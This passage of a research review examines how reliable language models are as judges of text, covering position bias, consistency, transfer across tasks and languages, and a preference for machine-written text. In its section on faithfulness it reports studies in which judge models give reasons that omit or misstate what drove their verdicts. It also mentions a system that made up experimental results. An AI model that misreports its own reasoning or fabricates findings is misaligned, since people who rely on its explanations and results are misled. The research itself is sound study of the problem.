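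Researchers can check a model's verdict on code by running the code. When a model rejects a program and offers a corrected version, Jin and Chen propose testing both. If the original passes and the correction does no better, the model was probably wrong to reject the original.

### Panels and second readers

A majority vote among several models can correct the errors of individual judges if the judges make different errors. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If they all fail on the same items, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the panel costs three times as much as one judge.

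Real panels seem closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found only small gains from panels when the judges' errors were strongly correlated. Models trained on similar text may share a preference for markdown or the same gap in knowledge, and a vote cannot remove an error that most members share. On the student programs that AICET describes, the best panel had about twice the maximum error of a statistical correction fitted to human labels. Panels are more useful against errors that differ between models. Yagubyan's two judges, for instance, chose the same majority verdict on only 76% of questions, so the results depended partly on the choice of judge.

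An alternative to voting is to have a second model check the first one's reasoning before giving the final verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and four biases on factual questions. GPT-4o was the most effective checker against the influence of majority opinion, authority and distracting details, while GLM-5 was the most effective against sycophancy. A model that resisted a bias was not necessarily good at spotting it in another model's reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant to several biases by itself, but it was a weak checker of Qwen2.5-72B's biased verdicts. Because the best checker depends on the bias, the method works best for researchers who already know which bias affects their judge.

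## Why errors go unnoticed and good agreement does not carry over

Researchers often do not know which biases affect their judge, because a judge can pass the usual checks and still be wrong. Raw agreement with people is the easiest check to pass. In the 100-answer example, a judge that accepts everything reaches 85% agreement because 85% of the answers are good. Stable verdicts, sensible written reasons, a high average and a good result in someone else's paper can also give false confidence.

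### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest test of judges up to June 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, which nine providers released between April 2024 and March 2026. They ran every judge at temperature zero with the same pairwise prompt.

The test used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, with human preferences as labels. It also used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, in which one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, in which one answer is better than the other. Norman and colleagues also measured repeat agreement, which is 1 if a judge gives the same verdicts every time it runs on the same items. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first, so 0 means no bias and 0.5 is the maximum. The table shows eight of the judges, with the rank among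 all 21 in brackets.

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Repeat agreement, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) | 0.932 | 0.083 |
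| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) | not tested | 0.045 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 (14) | 0.578 (12) | 0.817 (13) | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) | 0.888 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) | 0.992 | 0.192 |

Some current models work through a problem in a hidden draft before they answer. To keep the judges comparable, Norman and colleagues switched this reasoning off or restricted it where they could. Models such as GPT-5.4 may therefore judge better in normal use than the table shows. The newest judge in the ranking dates from March 2026.

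Raw agreement can be misleading on RewardBench because its standard loading script puts the better answer first in every pair. A judge that always chose the first answer would agree with the labels 100% of the time. Kappa would be 0 for every judge, however accurate, because the labels never vary. Norman and colleagues avoided both problems by randomising the order.

They also conclude that 85% agreement on MT-Bench means a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But with the chance rate of one third that they state, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 on the same items would require chance agreement of 71%.

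The agreement figure of 0.85 and the kappa of 0.48 were almost certainly calculated from different items. The paper excludes comparisons that people called a tie from its agreement percentage, but mentions no such exclusion for kappa. If the items do differ in this way, correcting for chance accounts for only about 15 of the 37 points between the two figures, and counting the ties accounts for the other 22.

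On JudgeBench, where every pair has a correct answer, chance agreement explains most of the gap between percent agreement and kappa. If chance agreement is one half, GPT-4o's 66.7% agreement gives a kappa of 0.33, close to the reported 0.309. The advice to report kappa is sound, but the conversion from 85% to 0.48 applies only to MT-Bench, not to agreement figures from other studies.

### Stable verdicts can be wrong every time

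Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had the highest repeat agreement in the study (0.992) but also the largest position bias (0.192). Swapping the order of the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Running the same prompt again cannot reveal this bias because the answers stay in the same order.

This combination, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, is expected at temperature zero because the model nearly repeats the same computation. High repeat agreement therefore mainly confirms that the setting works. Choosing a judge by its repeat agreement can mean choosing a much less accurate one. MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest repeat agreement on MT-Bench (0.888), but its kappa on JudgeBench was more than twice that of Qwen 3 8B.

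Models can also give consistent pointwise scores that agree poorly with people's scores. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama-3-8B gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average score from nine people, and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen's had a correlation of 0.340 and were 9.5 points too high.

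Comparing the two models with each other would not have exposed the problem either, because their scores correlated at 0.531, higher than either model's correlation with people. Unclear human labels are unlikely to explain the problem, since the nine people's scores correlated at 0.967 on average. Both judges are 7- or 8-billion-parameter models from 2024, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so the size of the errors is weak evidence about leading judges.

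A judge's verdict can also stay the same when it should change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which shares its main title with the MT-Bench paper, tested this on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with written grading criteria. The researchers kept the conversation and the criterion fixed and reversed the answer, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some rewritten answers may not have fully reversed the relevant point, which would make the judge look worse than it is.

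The same paper found that the verdict was associated with the text of the criterion. If answers usually meet a criterion, a judge that accepts most of them can agree well with people on ordinary material and still miss an answer that violates it.

### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

People tend to find a judge's written reasons convincing. While collecting labels for MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, but the same figures could also arise if its reasons were persuasive whether or not its verdicts were right.

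A judge's explanation is faithful if it describes what led to the verdict. Chehbouni and colleagues point to studies in which asking judges for explanations brought their scores closer to human scores. Some of these studies checked whether the explanations were coherent or stable, and others did not evaluate them, but none tested whether they were faithful.

The date-label experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues also tested the faithfulness of the judges' stated reasons by counting how often they mentioned the date. On factual questions, four of the six judges never mentioned it, although the labels changed their choices.

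The other two judges mentioned the label more often but were at least as affected by it. Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons, and the swap shifted its choices by 37 percentage points. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 57% and 32 points. On creative writing, mentions fell to 0% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen, but the swap still shifted their choices by 31 and 29 points. When the labels described the author as a human, an expert or a language model, mentions rarely exceeded 2% for any judge. *The Silent Judge* (2025) used the same two measures and found that the justifications never mentioned the labels.

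Marioriyad and colleagues' prompt listed the choice before the reason, so the models probably produced their verdicts before writing any justification. Reasons written first might be more faithful, but models can still leave out what influenced them. Both papers cite earlier work in which models followed hidden hints without mentioning them in their step-by-step reasoning.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) use the term rationalization bias for persuasive explanations that cite features which did not cause the verdict. They asked judges to compare summaries by a language model with summaries by older software that extracts sentences from the source. The judges saw the pairs with no labels, true labels, swapped labels, an uninformative badge, or swapped labels followed by the true ones.

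Tapwal and colleagues report substantial effects from swapping labels and badges in a dataset of 1,000 summaries. One of their measures uses only the pairs on which the verdict stayed the same after the labels were swapped. If the explanation now leans towards the false label, it has changed while the decision has not, so it is a poor guide to how the judge decided. They also measure how much the explanation's text changes, which is harder to interpret because wording can also differ between two runs of the same prompt.

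Tapwal and colleagues' remedy is to have the judge write notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source, before it states any preference. The judge cannot change the notes afterwards and must base its scores on them alone. They report that this made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to the labels. It also makes the notes easier to check, because a person can look up whether a cited passage is in the source and supports the note.

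### Averages that hide the difficult cases

An overall agreement figure combines easy and hard items. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were of similar quality, and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. If 900 of 1,000 comparisons are easy and a judge gets 95% of those right, it can choose at random on the other 100 and still reach about 90% overall.

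An average over human raters can hide disagreement too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), people and language models scored the same essays from the Thai bar exam. For one answer, the human scores were 1, 7 and 8, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The human average was 5.3 and the models' average was 5.7, which looks like excellent agreement, but no person gave a score close to either.

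The examiners disagreed about how to score an answer to a legal question. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion but did not name the decisive provision. One examiner gave it minimal credit, while another accepted the provision as implied. Claude noted the same omission in its justification and scored the answer in the middle of the scale. This is only one of the 15 answers that both groups scored, so it does not show how often such cases occur. But a researcher could not have told from the agreement among the three models that the score depended on a disputed standard.

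### From one task to another

In Norman and colleagues' paper, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The abstract gives the largest shift in rank as 14 places, but the text gives this drop as 15, which the published kappas support. A model may be able to recognise which answer people would prefer, as MT-Bench requires, but not which solution to a mathematics problem is correct, as JudgeBench requires.

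Part of the drop occurs because the judges are so close together on MT-Bench, where all 21 have kappas between 0.376 and 0.511 and a small difference can change a rank by several places. On JudgeBench, the kappas run from 0.271 to 0.875, and progress between models is much easier to see. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, released over almost two years, scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench.

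Bias measurements may not carry over between tasks either. Swapping the order of the answers changed 8% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 4% and 2%. A judge that seems unaffected by answer order on one set of answers can therefore be affected on another, particularly if it cannot identify the right answer.

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH (not JudgeBench), contains 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-labelled items in total. They tested 11 models available in 2024. On tasks with categorical labels, GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.28. On LLMBar, its kappa was 0.84 for ordinary pairs but only 0.58 for pairs designed to mislead.

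The table compares kappas for two of the models on five datasets. The last column shows how well individual people agreed with the pooled human label. This slightly overstates their agreement, because each person's own vote counts towards the pooled label.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x22B | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS (factual consistency of summaries) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Inferential strategies (types of reasoning) | 0.42 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
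| Persona Chat (dialogue) | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Topical Chat (dialogue) | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 (conversation safety) | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0.27 |

On QAGS, GPT-4o was almost as good as an individual person. On Topical Chat, it was barely better than chance, although people agreed with one another reasonably well. A different model did best on each of the two dialogue datasets, so the judge with the best average would not be the best for every task. On DICES-990, both models agreed with people less often than chance would predict.

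Refusals explain part of the poor results on safety. When a model gave no valid verdict, Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random one, which pulls kappa towards zero. But random verdicts alone would not produce a clearly negative kappa. Newer models may refuse less often and judge better, so the individual figures may not apply to them.

A judge's measured agreement also depends on who the human raters are. On graded tasks, all the models in JUDGE-BENCH correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, but call this speculative. If they are right, testing a judge against crowd workers would overstate how well it agrees with experts, which matters for a study that needs a lawyer's or doctor's opinion.

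The models' judgments also agreed more closely with people's on human-written text than on machine-written text. The two groups of datasets differ in task and label, so authorship may not be the cause. Still, good agreement on student essays is weak evidence that a judge can grade a chatbot's essays.

Accuracy can vary between kinds of question within one dataset. In Tiwari's experiment, Llama-3-8B's correlation with human judgments was 0.592 on factual questions and 0.026 on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's was 0.506 on mathematics and 0.154 on instruction following. Each category had 60 answers, so the exact values are uncertain, but the overall correlations of 0.275 and 0.340 describe few of the categories well. *C2-Faith* (2026) inserted faulty steps into chains of reasoning and deleted necessary ones, and found that the ranking of judges depended on the task.

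### From one language to another

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same questions and answers in several languages, covering five tasks and 25 languages in total. A judge that responded only to content would give the same verdict in every language. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, with each language counted as a rater.

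This figure is hard to interpret because every answer in the test was a correct reference answer. Nearly all verdicts should therefore be "correct", and kappa can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. On question answering, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers, but its kappa across languages was only 0.14. It follows that any two languages received the same verdict on about 96% of the items.

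GPT-4o had the study's highest kappa, 0.54, on summaries. It accepted only 66% of them, and together these figures imply that its verdicts in two languages matched on about 79% of the items. GPT-3.5's verdicts on question answering matched more often, despite a much lower kappa.

The inconsistency is clearer on mathematics. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 64% of the correct answers, and by the same calculation, its verdicts in two languages matched on 59% of the items, compared with 54% expected by chance. Its verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of only 0.002. Consistency was generally worse in low-resource languages such as Telugu, in which models have relatively little text to learn from, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

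The test also contains no wrong answers, so it measures only sensitivity. A judge that accepted everything in every language would look perfect. Consistency across languages does not guarantee accuracy when the correct verdict varies. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), the basic judge had its highest Fleiss' kappa (0.55) on a dataset where it was 56% accurate. On the dataset where it was most accurate (74%), its kappa was 0.24.

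### Changes in the model behind the same name

Even a judge tested on the right task and language can change after the test. Most leading models run on the provider's computers, and Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update them without notice. Bavaresco and colleagues add that a provider may retrain or retire a closed model at any time, which can make later comparisons invalid or impossible. Neither group measured how much verdicts change as a result. Norman and colleagues collected all their data within five weeks and recommend a longer study.

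A moderate change in a judge could easily be mistaken for progress in the system it grades. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers, and an update reduces the share of bad answers it rejects from 90% to 80%. The reported pass rate of a system with 70% good answers would rise from 69.5% to 72.5%, although the system had not changed. A researcher could make this mistake by grading an old method before the update and a new one after it.

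A name such as "gpt-4o" can refer to different versions over time, so using a dated version reduces the risk that the judge will change. Fu and Liu, for example, specified the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Of the 21 model names that Norman and colleagues list, only those for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 include a full date. A downloaded model stays the same as long as the researcher keeps the same files and software. Such a model is not necessarily a worse judge, since the downloadable Llama-3.1-70B had the same average kappa as GPT-4o in JUDGE-BENCH.

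### Published agreement in place of a test

Researchers still use published results to justify using judges in new settings. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers from a large archive of language research. In 23, researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. Eight papers reported no check, and in the other two, researchers tested only whether the judge was consistent.

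Some judges were checked only in English, where checks are least needed. According to the survey, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge to rate dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023) translated MT-Bench into Arabic and relied on evidence about the judge from the English version. Duwal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as their only judge of Nepali text, citing earlier work on the languages it covers. These papers do not show that a judge that works well in English also works well in Nepali, though it may.

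An agreement figure describes one version of a model, with one prompt, on one set of texts, compared with one group of raters. A new study usually changes several of these, and the published figure does not show which changes matter. Published figures can help researchers choose which judges to test. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, for example, are reasonable candidates because they were among the top four judges on all three benchmarks. But a researcher who used MT-Bench to choose between Llama 3.3 70B and MiniMax M2.7 would have picked Llama, whose kappa on JudgeBench was less than half of MiniMax's. To find out how well a judge agrees with people in a new study, the researcher has to compare it with human labels on that study's own material.

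## Preference for machine-written text over human-written text

Several studies since 2023 have found that language models acting as judges choose machine-written text more often than people do, although a few have found no such preference. A judge that favours one side will distort a comparison between machine-written and human-written text no matter how many items it grades, so human labels are especially important in these studies.

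### When a preference counts as bias

A judge may pick the machine-written text in 80% of pairs because that text is better. Models write clearly, and the human-written text in these tests is often everyday prose, such as a seller's product listing. To tell whether the judge is biased, the researcher also needs to know how often people choose the machine-written text when they read the same pairs without being told who wrote which. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *AI–AI bias* and infer bias only where models choose machine-written text more often than people do.

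The test also needs to control for length, since models often write more than people, and for order, since position bias can hide a preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first text 80% of the time, and otherwise picks the machine-written text 90% of the time. If every pair appears in both orders, this judge picks the machine-written text only 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

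Even with these controls, a gap between the judge and people is not always bias, because uncertain or inattentive raters drift towards 50%. Suppose the machine-written text is better in a share q of the pairs, and a person picks the better text with probability a. Then

human rate = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

Suppose the machine-written text is better in 80% of pairs and human raters pick the better text 70% of the time. The raters would then choose the machine-written text in 62% of pairs. A perfect judge would choose it in 80%, so the 18-point gap would come from the raters' mistakes. There is stronger evidence of bias when people mostly choose the human-written text and the judge mostly chooses the machine-written one, because random mistakes by the raters cannot explain that difference.

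### The warning in the G-Eval paper

Liu and colleagues raised the problem in the 2023 paper that introduced G-Eval. They used a dataset in which raters had compared freelance writers' summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. They grouped the pairs by whether raters preferred the human summary, GPT-3.5's, or neither, then had GPT-4 score every summary.

GPT-4 partly followed the raters' preferences, giving higher scores to the human summaries they preferred than to those they did not. But it gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score than the human summaries in all three groups, even where raters had preferred the human ones. The differences were small, with all averages between 3.75 and 4 on a five-point scale.

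Liu and colleagues gave two possible reasons. The first is that GPT-4 may judge summaries by the same criteria GPT-3.5 uses to write them. The second is that the human labels were very unreliable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance-level agreement. With labels this noisy, the pairs in which people "preferred" the human summary are close to a random selection. An unbiased judge that found GPT-3.5's summaries slightly better overall would then score them higher in every group. The experiment, which Liu and colleagues called preliminary, raises the possibility of bias but does not prove it.

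### Products, abstracts and films

Laurito and colleagues based their experiments on studies of job discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. They gave language models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to choose.

*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the early version of the paper, covered 109 products and 100 scientific papers. GPT-4 chose the product with GPT-4's description in 87% or 88% of pairs, depending on which of two prompts was used to write the descriptions, while people chose it in 28%. One prompt did not ask for an attractive description, because earlier attempts had produced exaggerated ones, but this hardly changed the result.

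For paper abstracts, GPT-4 chose its own version in 77% of pairs and people chose it in 60%. Since people also preferred the machine-written abstracts, those abstracts may have been better, and Laurito and colleagues called this result inconclusive. The 60% also counts "no preference" answers in the total, while the 77% leaves out invalid answers. Among people who made a choice, 167 of 255 (65%) chose GPT-4's abstract, which reduces the gap from 17 points to 12. For products, leaving out "no preference" answers raises the human figure only to 30%.

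The published version added 250 film plot summaries and used five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, as both writers and judges. The table shows how often people chose the item with the machine-written text, and the average rate for the models.

| Text | Writer | Models chose it | People chose it | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Product descriptions | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
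| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The product results show a clear reversal. The results for GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries are weaker evidence, because mistakes by the human raters could explain both gaps. If the models were always right, people who recognised the better text 70% of the time would choose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time and its film summaries 58% of the time, which are the rates in the table.

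The human baseline had only 13 research assistants, with six for each kind of text. Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary and recommend a larger study. They showed the judging models every pair in both orders. For the abstracts, they also asked the writing models to match the human text's length, because the machine-written abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long. They discuss this step only for the abstracts, so length may have contributed to the other results.

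Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, later rebuilt the published results from 21,828 valid choices in the original paper's data. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 77% to 95% of cases, at least 41 percentage points more often than people did, which suggests that the product result does not depend on one unusual judge. Żatuchin found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text, a separate question that the next section covers.

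Żatuchin also found that position bias had hidden some of the models' preferences. In the 27 runs with the necessary records, the model chose the same position in both orders for a median of 40% of items. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of trials on items where it chose the same text in both orders. The 83% is not a corrected win rate, because these may be the items on which one text was clearly more appealing, but it does show that a moderate win rate can hide a strong preference.

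These experiments asked models to choose a product, paper or film based on its description, while researchers usually ask a judge to grade the text itself. A persuasive description is weak evidence that a product is good, so choosing by it is arguably a mistake. When the task is to grade the writing, responding to style in the same way may be partly justified.

### Summaries with different wording

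*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the preference depends on how much a machine-written summary differs from the human one. Nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters made more than 94,000 judgments on summaries of news and how-to articles. The human summaries were 95 to 105 words long, and the prompt asked the models to write about 100 words. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a summary won only if the judge chose it both times.

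Fang and colleagues measured similarity in wording by averaging four BLEU and ROUGE scores. Most of the machine-written summaries scored below 0.55. To get summaries with higher scores, they had two of the models rephrase the human summaries while keeping as many long phrases as possible.

The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of similarity. All but the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, chose the machine-written summary more often when its wording was less similar to the human one. When the two summaries were similar, the judges more often changed their choice after the order was swapped. Mistral 7B, for example, chose the machine-written summary less than 25% of the time when the similarity score was above 0.5.

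Some of this pattern would occur whatever the reason for the preference, because a judge cannot consistently prefer one of two nearly identical texts. The rephrased summaries are better evidence of the reason. Although a model produced them, the judges' preference largely disappeared when the summaries kept enough of the human wording, which suggests that the judges respond to wording rather than to machine authorship itself.

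Fang and colleagues had no human raters, so their study cannot show that the preference is a bias. Quality alone is a less likely explanation, though, because the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and Mistral 7B showed similar preferences for summaries by Gemma 3 1B, a very small model that is unlikely to summarise much better than people. Without human ratings, this is still a guess, and small judges may behave differently from leading ones.

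### Stories scored on eleven criteria

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 stories by more recent models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. People and a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each story from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, and neither was told who had written it. The judge scored one criterion per prompt.

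The judge scored the machine-written stories significantly higher on all eleven criteria. It gave every machine-written story the maximum score on six criteria, including originality and creativity. People's scores differed significantly only on authenticity and elaboration, where the machine-written stories also scored higher. The table shows how many points higher the machine-written stories scored than the human-written ones.

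| Criterion | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 |
| Authenticity | +0.23 | +0.55 |
| Elaboration | +0.37 | +0.14 |
| Creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| Average of all eleven | +0.14 | +0.40 |

The averages suggest that the judge's preference was nearly three times as strong as people's. People also scored the machine-written stories higher on ten of the eleven criteria, although most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. With only about 2.2 human ratings per story, the study could easily have missed a modest preference among people.

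The judge and people gave the machine-written stories almost the same advantage on creativity. But the judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity, so the machine-written stories could score at most 0.10 higher. Among the human stories alone, the judge's scores also correlated only weakly with people's scores. The highest rank correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, and the correlation for surprise was 0.01.

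Two features of the design make the comparison less direct. The human and machine-written stories were based on different writing prompts, so they are not matched pairs. The website also offered every story in Italian, the native language of 105 of the 115 raters. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was reading a model's wording. This could have made the two groups of stories seem more alike to the raters than to the judge.

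### Research papers and other expert writing

In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated the review process of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They took 100 human papers and had DeepSeek models write 100 others from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1, acting as the reviewers, gave the machine-written papers an average score of 6.21 out of 10 and the human papers 5.94. The machine-written paper won in 66% of the matched pairs, the human paper won 26%, and the rest were ties. With an acceptance threshold of 6, the simulation accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones. GPT-4o and a small version of Gemini 2.5 also scored the machine-written papers higher on three topics.

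To save time, the system that wrote the papers predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so the reviewer model rewarded papers whose findings were made up. The human annotators did not know that the results were predicted.

Li and colleagues had people compare the 15 pairs in which the judge scored the machine-written paper above the human one by the largest margins. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing the authorship. They agreed with the judge in only 10 of 30 verdicts (33.3%) and preferred the human paper in 17 (56.7%), even though Li and colleagues had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to hide obvious clues. Thirty verdicts are too few to show that people generally prefer the human papers. The result also does not apply to all 100 pairs, because these 15 were the ones where a large error by the judge was most likely.

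*LitReview Arena* (2026), which evaluates systems that draft literature reviews, also found a reversal. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a Qwen model used as the judge rated them 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. These are Elo ratings, calculated from wins and losses as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means about ten wins per loss, so the 2,180-point gap implies that the judge almost never preferred the human draft. The judge agreed moderately well with experts on whether a draft covered the right papers (a correlation of 0.552), but agreed less on structure and on whether the sources supported the claims.

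*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found a similar pattern in feedback on students' work. Models scored their own feedback higher than human experts did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. Some of this may be self-preference, but the judge also ranked two teaching assistants in the opposite order from people.

### Tests that found no preference

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that model judges had no preference for machine-written text. They used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage, and 556 people and 13 models were asked to choose which version better matched the named style. Without authorship labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time and people chose it 55.3% of the time, so the models favoured machine-written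 text slightly less than the human baseline.

The task may explain why these results differ from Laurito and colleagues'. Queneau was an accomplished writer, and "which passage better matches this style?" is a narrower question than "which product do you recommend?" The book may also have been in the models' training data, which could make Queneau's wording as familiar to them as GPT-4's.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, also found no evidence of a bias linked to machine-written text in a preliminary study of judges that evaluate search systems. Such judges usually assess whether a text is relevant to a query, and style can affect that judgement less than a judgement of overall quality. The two studies suggest that judging by a specific criterion may weaken the preference. But Tutone and colleagues' judge scored narrowly defined criteria one at a time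 and still favoured machine-written stories on all of them.

### Possible explanations

Judges like a text less when they are told a model wrote it. In Haverals and Martin's label experiments, models chose GPT-4's passages over Queneau's only 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct, but 64.1% of the time when the labels were swapped. People reacted in the same direction but less strongly, choosing GPT-4's passages 47.8% and 61.5% of the time. If judges prefer unlabelled machine-written text, the cause is therefore more likely to be something in the text itself than recognition that a model wrote it.

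Judges may prefer machine-written text because its style is familiar. Li and colleagues tested this by having a model reword human papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to keep the content the same. After the model had reworded 40% of the text, the average review score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point increase is almost as large as the 0.27-point gap between machine-written and human papers in the main test, so wording alone can considerably affect a judge's score.

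A paper's tone also seems to matter. Human-written papers with more negative terms in the abstract, such as "risk", "bias" or "limitation", tended to score lower. Machine-written papers with more of these terms scored higher, perhaps because they presented the same subjects more positively. These are only correlations, and papers about risks may differ from other papers in many other ways.

A related explanation is that judges favour text they find predictable. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text's words are to a language model, so predictable text has low perplexity. Żatuchin cites earlier work in which judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it. Search systems may work similarly. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier studies in which search systems ranked machine-written passages above human-written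 ones with the same meaning. It also describes a hypothesis that these systems treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance.

In the story experiment, the judge's scores fell as perplexity rose on all eleven criteria. But the machine-written stories scored higher overall. If they were also more predictable, any other feature that distinguished them from the human stories could produce this correlation. Among the machine-written stories alone, the correlation was very weak and in the opposite direction, although the judge gave most of them the same score. People's ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose. Predictability may contribute to the preference, but this experiment cannot separate its effect from those of style or quality.

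Some of the preference may reflect real quality. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a model had tried to improve, and tended to find the model's versions clearer and more exciting. They were divided on trustworthiness and authenticity, and preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. Some of the higher scores for polished papers in *LLM-REVAL* may therefore have been deserved. That experiment did not include human ratings of the polished versions, so it shows that wording affects the score but not whether the effect is an error.

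Weak human baselines could also make the bias look larger than it is. If the human text is poor, an unbiased judge will favour the model's version, and blind raters should too. This explanation does not fit the product descriptions or the literature reviews, where people preferred the human text. Careless or poorly qualified raters are a bigger problem, because their ratings can hide a real difference in quality. That could explain much of the gap for abstracts and films, and perhaps for the stories.

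The best-supported conclusion is that many judges rate machine-like wording higher than people do, by an amount that depends on the task. Researchers could separate style from quality by having a model reword human texts, checking that the content had not changed, and asking both the judge and a large group of qualified people to compare the versions blind. If the judge favored the reworded texts more than people did, better content could not explain the difference.

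### Evidence on frontier models

The studies that compare model judges with people include text by recent models, but most of their judges are older. GPT-5.2 wrote some of the stories in Tutone and colleagues' test and some of the drafts in *LitReview Arena*. The judge in the story test was Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024; Laurito and colleagues' judges date from 2023 and 2024; and Li and colleagues' main reviewer was a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. None of these studies compares a leading 2026 judge with blind human raters on the same pairs while controlling for length and order.

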